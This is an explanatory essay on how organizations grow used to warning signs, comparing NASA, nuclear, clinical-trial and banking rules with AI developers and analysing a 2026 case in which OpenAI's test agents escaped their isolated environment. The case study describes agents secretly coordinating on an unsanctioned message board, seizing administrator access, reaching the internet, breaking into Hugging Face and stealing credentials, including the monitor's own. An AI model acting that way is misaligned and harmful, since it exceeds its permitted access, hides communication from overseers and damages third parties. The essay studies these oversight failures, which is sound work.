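# Institutional defenses against habituation to AI anomalies

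## How does an organization stop noticing warning signs, and where could it be prevented?

Organizations that operate hazardous technology get used to anomalies gradually. A system misbehaves, no disaster follows, and the people responsible for it come to see the misbehavior as normal. When something slightly worse happens, they compare it with the earlier misbehavior and see only a small difference. Researchers have described this process in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power. Since late 2025, several writers have argued that companies building and using artificial intelligence (AI) are also prone to it, because AI models often do things nobody asked for and most of those things cause little damage.

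Telling people to stay vigilant is a weak remedy because they generally believe they already are. Safety researchers therefore propose mostly institutional remedies. The five that recur are fixing criteria in advance, using independent investigators, routinely treating near misses as failures, tracking severity over the years, and periodically changing outside reviewers.

### The basic terms

An *anomaly* is system behavior that the designers or operators did not intend or expect, whether or not it does harm. A *near miss* is an event that did little or no harm but could have done serious harm under slightly different conditions. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) gives the example of two aircraft nearly colliding. A *precursor* is an event or condition that forms part of a known or plausible path to a serious accident. The Academy's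 *A Note on Definitions* (2004) treats a near miss as a particularly severe precursor, because the chain of events leading to an accident lacks only one link. Other precursors may be many links away from an accident.

Suppose a company tests an AI agent (a model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser) on a machine that should have no internet connection. If the agent deletes a scratch file without being asked, that is an anomaly and probably nothing more. A network error that leaves the machine connected is a precursor, even if the agent never uses the connection. If the agent uses the connection to reach another firm's live database, and damages nothing only because its task happened to end there, the company has had a near miss.

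Harmless anomalies deserve attention because the failure mechanism behind them may later cause a much worse event. NASA's handbook on precursor analysis (2011) treats them as potential precursors for this reason.

The *alarm threshold* is how severe an anomaly must be before an organization stops work, escalates or investigates. *Threshold drift* is a rise in that threshold caused by repeated exposure to anomalies rather than by evidence that the risk is lower.

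### Vaughan's account

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the *normalization of deviance*. Her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger popularized the phrase, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. NASA had kept flying shuttles even though the O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets repeatedly came back damaged.

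Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, uses "normalized" to mean that a work group, in its official decisions, considered information it had first regarded as a sign of danger and reinterpreted it as acceptable. The sequence begins when hardware returns in a condition that the design did not predict. Engineers then make an assessment, which may be quite careful. For the O-rings, their analysis indicated that a second ring would hold if the first one failed. The group then formally documents the risk as tolerable. The accepted condition becomes the new baseline, and the group measures the next piece of damage against it instead of against the original expectation of no damage.

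Nobody takes this last step consciously, but it can leave traces in the paperwork. In *System Effects*, Vaughan cites the presidential commission on the accident, which found that NASA, under its system for tracking anomalies, paid attention only to those "outside the data base."

Vaughan regards the first acceptance of an anomaly as the critical one. One manager told her that after it, "You can't go back." Any damage had counted as a departure from the design until then, but afterward people argued only about how much to accept. Each later decision looked correct and unremarkable on its own, and the participants did not see that the decisions all pointed the same way.

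The way information arrived made the trend harder to see. Some signals were mixed, because engineers found damage, fixed an apparent cause (a piece of lint on a ring could be enough), and then saw several clean flights. Others were weak, such as severe damage after a run of cold nights that engineers thought unlikely to recur. Eventually the signals became routine. Once erosion appeared on every flight, its regularity reassured engineers that they understood the joint. Schedule pressure mattered too. NASA did halt flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but Vaughan argues that it could not spare the time to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate.

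Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed every launch decision rule, and that their confidence came partly from having followed them. Stricter enforcement would therefore have changed little. In popular use, "normalization of deviance" often means nearly the opposite, that people got away with breaking safety rules. Vaughan's finding also raises the possibility of *ritual compliance*, in which people go through the steps of a safety procedure when it no longer affects decisions or risk.

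In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam had broken off the fuel tank for years without causing disaster. The investigating board found the same pattern of decisions that Vaughan had found behind the first loss. Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so its finding does not independently confirm hers. Still, two such cases in one agency, seventeen years apart, are hard to dismiss as coincidence.

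### A worked example of the moving baseline

Whether an organization reacts to gradually worsening anomalies can depend on the baseline it uses. Suppose the severity of its anomalies starts at 1.00 and rises by 10% each period, and the organization reacts only when severity is at least 25% above the baseline. If the baseline is the previous period, severity is always 1.10 times the baseline, so the organization never reacts. If the baseline is the first period, severity rises to 1.10, 1.21 and then 1.33 times the baseline, so the organization reacts at the third increase.

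| Step | Severity | Alarm threshold if the reference is the previous period | Alarm threshold if the reference is the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.25 (alarm) |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.95 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 10.83 | 12.31 | 1.25 |

With the moving reference, a manager at step 25 could truthfully say that the policy had never changed, because the company still investigates anything 25% worse than last time. But by then severity has risen more than tenfold, and the alarm threshold has risen with it, always staying slightly higher.

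More generally, suppose severity grows by a fraction *g* per period and the organization tolerates an increase of *t*. A fixed reference triggers the alarm at the first step *n* for which (1 + *g*)ⁿ ≥ 1 + *t*, while a reference that moves every period triggers it only if *g* ≥ *t*. Comparing with three periods earlier helps somewhat, since it would catch growth of 10%. But at 2% growth that ratio stays at 1.06 and never triggers the alarm, while the fixed reference triggers it at the twelfth step.

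The example assumes a single agreed scale of severity, which seldom exists for real anomalies. It also assumes that the first period is a sound standard. If the organization was already too tolerant then, a fixed reference preserves the mistake.

### When a weaker reaction is justified

People can also become less alarmed because they have correctly learned that an anomaly is harmless. Some of what frightens the operators of a new machine at first is harmless, and an organization that could never relax about anything would soon have more investigations than it could handle. Relaxing is learning rather than drift when engineers have found the cause of an anomaly and can show why it will not grow into something serious. Knowing only that it has happened many times and nobody was hurt is weak evidence where accidents are rare. The shuttle had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last, and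 a vehicle that fails on one flight in twenty would still have about a 29% chance of getting through 24 flights intact.

NASA later turned the distinction into a working rule. In *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, Maggio, Groen and colleagues describe three trial sessions, beginning in November 2007, in which specialists reviewed shuttle anomalies one by one. For each anomaly, they graded how likely the mechanism was to produce a serious failure, and how likely that failure was to have severe consequences. They needed at least two types of evidence to grade either as "unlikely." Operating experience could count as proof that something can happen, but not as evidence that it won't, because using it that way "would tend to normalize deviance."

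The specialists could still dismiss anomalies, sometimes quickly. For example, they screened out a fault in a monitoring instrument if nobody relied on that instrument for real-time decisions, automatic control, warnings or managing backup systems. This reason depends on what the instrument does, so it is as valid on the hundredth flight as on the first. The method worked less well when nobody knew the mechanism behind a fault. Maggio and colleagues note that the teams then could not work out where else the same fault might occur or how severe it might be.

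### The argument that AI developers are drifting

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay. His main concern was prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model obeys the attacker instead of its user. In the core passage, quoted by Willison (2025), Rehberger argues that vendors let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions, that this usually goes well, and that over time vendors become less careful or drop human oversight. He writes that "organizations confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." Shostack (2026) endorsed the comparison in *Secure By Design roundup*.

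In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. He included himself among the people who give these agents almost complete control of their computers and feel reassured each time nothing breaks. He admitted that every six months he had forecast a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that none had come. A record without accidents cannot show whether he overestimated the danger or users have been lucky so far.

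*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) examines the laboratories, whereas Rehberger wrote about products. It finds four conditions there that also preceded earlier disasters: pressure to ship, false assurance from past success, organizational structures that keep safety information from decision-makers, and weakening independent oversight. The paper cites the July 2026 intrusion in which, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under test compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

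This shows that the conditions for drift exist, but not that drift has occurred. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their historical cases all ended in catastrophe, so they cannot tell from these cases how often such conditions lead to one. They also acknowledge that the evidence from AI companies fits honest learning as well as it fits normalization. As a partial test, they propose checking whether a company's safety policy revisions follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest normalization.

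They also identify a difficulty that seems to me more serious for AI. The failures of AI models are more diffuse than the erosion of an O-ring, which an engineer can remove and measure, and often no one can say clearly whether a given behavior is an anomaly at all. Under NASA's rule, an anomaly should stay open until someone understands its mechanism, so a developer that applied the rule strictly might have a great many open cases.

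### Four points where drift enters

An anomaly affects later policy only if somebody notices it, classifies it, decides what to do about it and remembers it. Drift can start at any of these steps, and the proposed defenses protect different ones.

People stop noticing warning signs when anomalies are common. Space shuttles came back from every mission with anomalies on many parts, so one more did not stand out. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators handled routine anomalies with informal workarounds and no systematic reporting because, as Barkett and colleagues explain, they could not treat each one as a potential crisis. *High-reliability organizations*, which run hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than the difficulty would suggest, have routines meant to prevent this. They treat a near miss as a failure, so that a small event gets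 some of the attention a large one would.

People may notice an anomaly but misclassify it, and those who check the classification often depend on those who made it. NASA's pre-launch review was formal, adversarial and open to all levels, yet it passed both the O-rings and the foam. Vaughan attributes this to the reviewers' reliance on information and analysis from the project groups. Two of the proposed defenses apply here. An *accident board*, a standing body separate from operator and regulator, investigates accidents to prevent the next one rather than to assign blame, so the people who had already accepted the risk no longer determine what happened. *Outside reviewers* are people or bodies not employed by the developer who evaluate, audit or investigate its systems. Replacing them addresses the *familiarity threat*, the risk that a long relationship makes a reviewer too trusting. However,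 Vaughan observes that newcomers who object may give way once they learn the reasoning behind a practice and hear that this is how things are done.

When an organization decides whether to continue, the drawbacks of stopping are visible and those of continuing usually are not. People who urge caution then have to prove that continuing is dangerous, when those who want to continue should have to prove that it is safe. An organization can try to settle the matter earlier with a *fixed criterion*, a written condition and the action that must follow when it is met. AI developers attempt this with *safety frameworks*, published policies that name dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each one requires. A criterion protects the organization only as long as nobody rewrites it when it becomes inconvenient.

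The baseline shifts as an organization loses its memory of earlier anomalies. Tracking severity over many years provides a fixed reference, as in the worked example, and an accident board's published reports can serve the same purpose. But people have to maintain the records and read them. After Challenger, NASA began to log all anomalies and analyze trends. Budget cuts later reduced the safety staff and the trend analysis deteriorated, while successful missions revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle. Vaughan reports that many at NASA thought the agency had changed so much since 1986 that there could be no parallel between the losses of Columbia and Challenger.

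## Did habituation cause OpenAI to miss the warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed related behavior three times in the preceding seven weeks. Habituation, like the drift that Vaughan described at NASA, may have contributed, most plausibly on June 27, but the published record supports this only weakly, and OpenAI has not said what the people involved were thinking. There is stronger evidence that teams did not share warnings with each other and that OpenAI had no rule for agents that behave this way.

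Habituation would mean that staff recognized a signal but did not act on it because earlier ones had come to nothing. At least three other causes could explain the same inaction. Ownership may have been unclear, so nobody had the job of acting. Staff may have lacked a category for the whole problem and handled only the part they had a name for. Or they may have seen a reason to stop but continued because of a deadline.

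The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI released on August 26, 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | Nothing that it has described |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
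| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known flaw |
| July 7 | The repaired service was running | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
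| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Began to stop the evaluation |
| July 20 | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | | Disclosed its role publicly |

### Late May

The message board was about two weeks old when the team saw it. On May 12, an agent had left a note in an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, although OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation.

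Habituation needs repeated exposure, and nothing published suggests that this team had seen anything similar before. A better explanation for the team's response to the message board is that it had no category for what it saw. OpenAI trains its models to communicate with one another when it gives them a tool for doing so, and a few notes between agents may have looked like a curiosity. But a missing category is a poor explanation for the team's response to the internet access, which was a containment failure of a kind that OpenAI had anticipated. OpenAI's technical report lists uncontrolled outbound network activity among the risks that the test environment's controls were meant to address.

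The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were reaching the open internet, but it was one team that knew, and OpenAI has not said which team or whom it told. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, concludes that the team decided not to interfere, halt work or pass the information up. He may be right, but OpenAI's report describes no such decision. The report is also consistent with the team having told the wrong people or filed a report that nobody read.

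Another precursor occurred on May 26, when agents in unrelated research created a repository on Hugging Face using credentials that its users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion, and it has not said whether anyone noticed at the time.

### The June 27 alert

The alert concerned a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for a way to connect. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

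The case for habituation is strongest here, because staff had correctly identified much of what was happening and let it continue. Agents at OpenAI also often misbehaved during tests. The company describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its designers did not intend, as a long-standing problem that it constantly works to patch. Staff who had watched many agents cheat could easily have taken this for one more case.

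A simpler possibility, though, is that learning the alert came from ExploitGym seemed to explain it completely, since agents in a hacking evaluation are supposed to probe and attack things. A new responder who had never seen a false alarm might have given the same advice. OpenAI has not published how it handled similar alerts earlier in the year, which one would need to know to tell the two explanations apart. If staff had stopped a run in January over something milder, that would show that the threshold for alarm had risen.

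The threshold may also have stayed the same while the models became more dangerous. OpenAI writes that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and that it now wants to "recalibrate" its response process for a new level of capability. An outdated threshold leads to the same inaction as a drifting one, but a fixed reference would not have solved this problem, because someone would have had to revise the reference as the models improved.

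### The outage and the restart

The agents had held administrator-level access to the package service since June 26, but responders returned to it only after the agents' heavy use caused an outage late on July 4. The responders then took the service offline, preserved its storage for investigation, rebuilt it, and reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6. This response suggests that they had not stopped caring about intrusions.

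OpenAI staff had seen message board activity in late May, and responders identified the board again on June 27. Yet according to OpenAI, eight days later the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know that the board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. This is the most informative fact in the record, and it favors unclear ownership over habituation as the explanation, since those leaders could not have become used to activity they didn't know about.

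The rebuild happened to erase the message board. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents had internet access again just after midnight UTC on July 8. They set up a new board the same day.

One part of the incident resembles Vaughan's account of the shuttle, in which engineers found damage, fixed an apparent cause and flew again. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found in the package service before it understood why agents were attacking the service. Its later analysis traced much of their behavior to tasks that may have been impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The evaluation restarted with the same tasks, whereas NASA's rule for precursor reviews would have kept the case open.

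OpenAI may have restarted quickly to keep its model releases on schedule. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes emails in which two employees told executives, months before the intrusion, that they worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no additional security protocols followed, according to a passage of the Times article reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*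 (2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation.

The two employees had identified a real gap. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Schedule pressure is a well-supported explanation for why executives refused to strengthen monitoring when employees asked.

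Deadline pressure is a weaker explanation for what staff did on particular days. Nothing published connects a deadline with the advice of June 27 or the restart of July 7, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company may instead have believed that its repairs had worked. On July 6, agents' first three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, although OpenAI has not said whether anyone was watching.

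### From the intrusion to the disclosure

During the intrusion, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with a researcher from Redwood Research, puts the number of agents that took part at roughly 700. OpenAI noticed none of this for about a week. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, attributes the delay to monitoring systems that failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Habituation cannot explain why people did not react to a signal they never received.

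OpenAI did get a signal on July 16, when Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI's responders had watched agents move through an internal network. Even so, OpenAI's report gives no sign that anyone asked whether the attacker might be one of its own agents. The company contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim. Three days later, while investigating a separate alert, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. According to the chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its own role when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

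On July 19, OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

OpenAI's reactions grew stronger as the events grew worse. It let the evaluation run in June, repaired a service in early July, and shut the evaluation down two weeks later. These three decisions are consistent with either a rising threshold for acting or one that was too high from the start, and they are too few to distinguish between the two.

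### What OpenAI concedes

OpenAI's account of the warnings changed over the summer. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It presented its findings as preliminary and did not mention the signals from May and June.

On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report and an accompanying blog post, whose wording differs on this point. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, which would be true of almost any accident. Only the blog post admits fault. It says the signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, and that weaknesses in how OpenAI responded to and escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident.

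Neither document mentions habituation. OpenAI's diagnosis is closest to a missing incident category combined with unclear responsibility. OpenAI writes that agents can behave in ways that do not fit traditional safety or security incident categories, and it has promised clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also faults the company's monitoring and governance. But the remedies a company announces are limited evidence about causes, because it is easier to write an escalation rule than to say publicly that experienced staff had stopped being alarmed.

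### What outsiders cannot check

Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's report contains no reasoning by any employee. This omission matters most for the question of habituation, because that question depends on what people had come to regard as normal. Notes from the June 27 on-call shift would help, as would a log of earlier alerts showing their severity and how staff responded to each. The outside investigators could not fill the gap because OpenAI's terms excluded the May training incidents and the company's own response. Jackson and Ford (2026) object in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company under investigation decided what the investigators saw.

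OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant. But serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. Even attentive staff could have missed this trend if they only counted incidents. The finding does not show that staff saw the trend and grew used to it, because OpenAI measured it only after the intrusion.

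Hindsight also distorts judgments of these warnings. The public knows about the signals of May 26, June 27 and July 5 because an intrusion followed them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff received that summer and correctly let pass. If there were hundreds, the June 27 decision was a more ordinary error than it now appears, and habituation is more likely to have caused it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

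### METR's stolen key

METR had a smaller lapse of its own in 2026. In March, attackers stole an API key, a credential that lets software use a company's AI models, from a tool that a METR researcher had put online. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. In August, METR (2026) explained why nobody had noticed and, unlike OpenAI, named habituation as a cause.

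METR's staff were used to experiments that consume very large numbers of tokens, the units of text that models process. They were also "very acclimated" to strange error messages from developers' systems, many of which meant nothing. So neither heavy use nor a burst of errors stood out. METR also cites its internal dashboard, which did not show all users when a developer was refusing requests because of heavy use, and the fact that it was not paying, which left it with no natural spending ceiling and no way to set a limit on that key.

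The habituation that METR describes differs from the normalization of deviance at NASA because nobody at METR examined the attackers' activity and judged it acceptable. Staff had learned, correctly, that most odd errors were harmless, so they overlooked the ones that were not. The other two reasons also suggest that habituation did damage partly because nothing else was in place to catch the theft. A spending limit would have worked even if staff were used to large volumes. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, set up monitoring for unusual use of keys, and worked to eliminate uninformative alerts. It classed the theft as a near miss because it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

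METR's account is a self-diagnosis, and METR had little to lose by publishing it because the credits were free. Even so, it is the kind of evidence missing from the OpenAI case. OpenAI's responders also worked where alarming activity was routine, because a hacking evaluation generates scans and attempted exploits by design. If they explained the June 27 decision the way METR's staff explained theirs, the case for habituation would be much stronger.

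## Do criteria fixed in advance hold once they become costly?

When OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the port sweep of June 27, no written rule told them whether to stop the evaluation. A fixed criterion would have settled that in advance, but people can waive a criterion once it becomes burdensome. Experience in spaceflight, nuclear power, medicine and banking suggests that such rules hold best when exceptions are short, visible and approved by someone outside the operation. It also suggests that a rule can hold and still do little good if it triggers too late.

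### The parts of a fixed criterion

Suppose a developer tests agents on machines that should have no internet connection. It could adopt a rule that if an agent reaches any outside address, the evaluation stops within an hour unless the head of security, who does not run evaluations, sends the whole company a signed explanation.

The rule's trigger is measurable, since a network log records contact with an outside address but not "concerning behavior." Stopping is the default, and the one-hour deadline keeps a debate from outlasting the evaluation. The rule also names the person who may waive it and requires that person to give an explanation that colleagues will read and remember.

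Real rules often lack one or more of these parts.

| Rule | Trigger | Default action | Deadline | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle launch constraint | Unresolved problem in a critical part | No launch | Before the next flight | The manager of the booster project |
| Nuclear technical specifications | Required equipment fails or degrades | Repair it or take a prescribed action, often shutdown | Stated separately for each item | The regulator |
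| Clinical-trial stopping boundary | Interim result passes a statistical limit | Committee recommends stopping | The scheduled analysis | The committee and the trial's sponsor |
| US bank closure rule | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Close the bank | 90 days | The bank's regulator, with the deposit insurer's agreement |

### The shuttle's launch constraint

In June 1985, inspectors in Utah took apart a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April. The main O-ring had never sealed. Hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches and had begun to erode the backup ring. The engineers' model had put the maximum erosion of the main ring at 0.090 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by placing a launch constraint on all later flights. A 1980 Marshall letter required a constraint to stay in place until engineers had resolved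 the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight.

Mulloy then waived the constraint for every flight, including six in a row before Challenger's last mission, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. At the hearings, he described a much weaker test than the one in the letter. His team had to show at each review that the latest damage was within its "experience base" and that earlier analysis still held. A commissioner suggested that the amount of damage accepted for flight had therefore increased as the damage got worse, and Mulloy agreed that this had happened with the ring that never sealed.

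Mulloy did have an engineering argument. Technicians had leak-tested the April joint at 100 pounds per square inch, a pressure at which putty in the joint could hide a badly seated ring. They had since raised the test pressure to 200, enough to expose one. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and he accepted that such holes were the main cause of erosion. The problem continued after the change, with 88% of flights having erosion or escaping gas at the nozzle joint.

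Mulloy could easily issue a waiver because he needed nobody else's agreement. NASA's rules required project managers to report launch constraints to the program level above Marshall, but this constraint never reached that level. Three senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

In December 1985, Marshall asked its contractor, Morton Thiokol, to close problems that had been open for six months or more. A Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although his team was still looking for a fix. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but staff marked the problem closed anyway on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, so the constraint never came up as an open item at Challenger's flight review.

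Another problem was that the constraint concerned the nozzle joint, but Challenger's booster failed at a field joint, which connects two segments of the rocket's casing. NASA had imposed no constraint for erosion in the field joints, although it had first appeared in 1981. Asked why, Mulloy said that his team had been observing erosion of the main rings in both types of joint, whereas damage to a backup ring was new. Habituation had thus influenced which anomalies led to a constraint. Still, the nozzle constraint applied to whole flights, so enforcing it would have kept Challenger on the ground.

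The commission concluded that the waivers appeared to have come at the expense of flight safety. This is compatible with Vaughan's finding that managers had followed every launch rule, because the rules gave Mulloy the power to waive the constraint. Vaughan had initially suspected misconduct and examined three apparent rule violations to test the idea, according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

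### Nuclear technical specifications

An American nuclear plant's license includes technical specifications, which list equipment that must work while the reactor runs. When a listed pump or generator fails, operators have a stated "completion time" to repair it. If they don't finish in time, they must take a prescribed action, such as shutting down the reactor.

Plant managers may depart from the specifications on their own authority only in an emergency, when they must act immediately to protect the public. Otherwise they need a waiver from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Appendix F Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019) describes the procedure. A regional administrator decides, with the agreement of headquarters. The managers must show, among other things, that they could not reasonably have avoided the situation, that they understand the cause,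 and that the added risk will be minimal. They must also account for earlier instances of the same problem. The deadline for complying still applies while the NRC considers the request, so managers who have not made their case in time must comply.

The NRC measures the added risk by multiplying the increase in the yearly frequency of core damage by the length of the waiver. Its guideline ceiling is 5 in 10 million. If a failed pump raised the frequency by 1 in 10,000 per year, a waiver could last up to 0.005 years, or about 44 hours. The ceiling is not a strict limit, but requests for more than five days should be rare.

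NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Notices of Enforcement Discretion* estimates that plants request enforcement discretion about four times a year, across more than 90 US reactors. Each request takes the plant about 150 hours of work, which the NRC values at $43,500. A large reactor can lose far more revenue than that in a single day offline, so the paperwork probably doesn't deter plants. They are more likely deterred because the NRC can refuse the request, publishes its decision, sends inspectors to follow up, and can still penalize the plant for any violation that made the request necessary.

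The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees*, a public list that goes back to 2000, has 20 entries for 2003 but only 16 for 2020 through 2025 combined. This decline does not prove that the NRC became stricter, because some plants can now calculate longer completion times from risk and so need fewer waivers. The list marks only two denials, but a plant that expects a refusal after an informal call may never apply. The Wolf Creek plant in Kansas received eight waivers between 2007 and 2024, which might indicate drift or a series of unrelated faults.

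Some waivers probably make a plant safer. The NRC considers a reactor safest when it is running at power or fully shut down, and moving between the two can add risk. A rule that forced a shutdown over every late repair would sometimes make the plant less safe.

The NRC is more careful with some of its rules than others. In *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, a critique of the agency, EFMR says that the NRC does a formal, structured analysis for waivers of technical specifications but not for other noncompliance. In February 2026, *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002* (Pham, 2026) directed NRC staff not to cite plants for certain violations of the rules on reporting non-emergency events. That exempts a whole class of violations, whereas a waiver of a technical specification covers one plant for a few days.

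### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Medical researchers fix criteria in advance partly because checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of mistaking luck for a real effect. In a large trial, a data monitoring committee looks at the accumulating results several times, while the doctors and patients stay unaware of them. If the committee finds clear evidence of benefit or harm, it can recommend stopping early. If a drug does nothing and the committee applies the usual 5% test of statistical significance at five evenly spaced looks, the chance that at least one look will wrongly suggest an effect is about 14%. With ten looks, it is about 19%.

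A stopping boundary brings the total back to 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used version in 1979. For five looks, the difference between the groups must exceed 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors at look *k*. This threshold falls from 4.56 at the first look, when there is little data, to 2.04 at the last. The guarantee depends on choosing the boundary before seeing results, because people who have seen a promising trend could choose a boundary it has already crossed.

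The Coronary Drug Project, an American heart trial that began in the 1960s, shows how a looser test can mislead. Several times in its early years, the death rate was lower on the drug clofibrate than on placebo by enough to pass the ordinary 5% significance test. The committee let the trial continue, and by the end the two death rates were nearly equal.

Committees that monitor clinical trials usually treat stopping boundaries as guidelines. Continuing after results cross the boundary for benefit, perhaps to learn more about side effects, does not raise the risk of a false positive, but it leaves patients on placebo without a drug that probably works. If a sponsor stops before the boundary and claims a benefit, the 5% limit on false positives no longer holds, and drug regulators may reject the result. Stopping early for safety is easier to defend. In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health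 ended a large trial of estrogen because of strokes, although the results had not crossed a preset boundary.

Committees deliberate in private, and nobody appears to publish a count of how often they depart from their boundaries. Trials are therefore better evidence of how to design a criterion than of how well one holds under pressure.

### Prompt corrective action in banking

After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics blamed US regulators for letting failing banks stay open while losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action," which ties mandatory steps to a bank's capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. Regulators place each bank in one of five categories, and an undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to restore its capital. Once tangible equity falls to 2% of assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close the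 bank. They can choose another course only if the deposit insurer agrees and they document their reasons.

The first severe test was the financial crisis that began in 2007. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, and each failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without ever triggering the process. The median loss was 27.7% of assets for failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1% for those that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the process was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

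GAO put much of the blame on the use of capital levels to trigger mandatory action. Bad loans damage a bank well before its accounts show a loss of capital, and nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. Regulators often knew about the trouble much earlier. Among 252 failed banks that GAO checked, more than four-fifths had been on a watch list within the previous two years, typically 631 days before they failed. But being on the list did not require regulators to act, and in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the last days.

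An earlier trigger would also have a drawback. In GAO's model, a sizable rise in bad loans (one standard deviation) increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. A rule that forced drastic action at that point would therefore mostly hit banks that were not about to fail.

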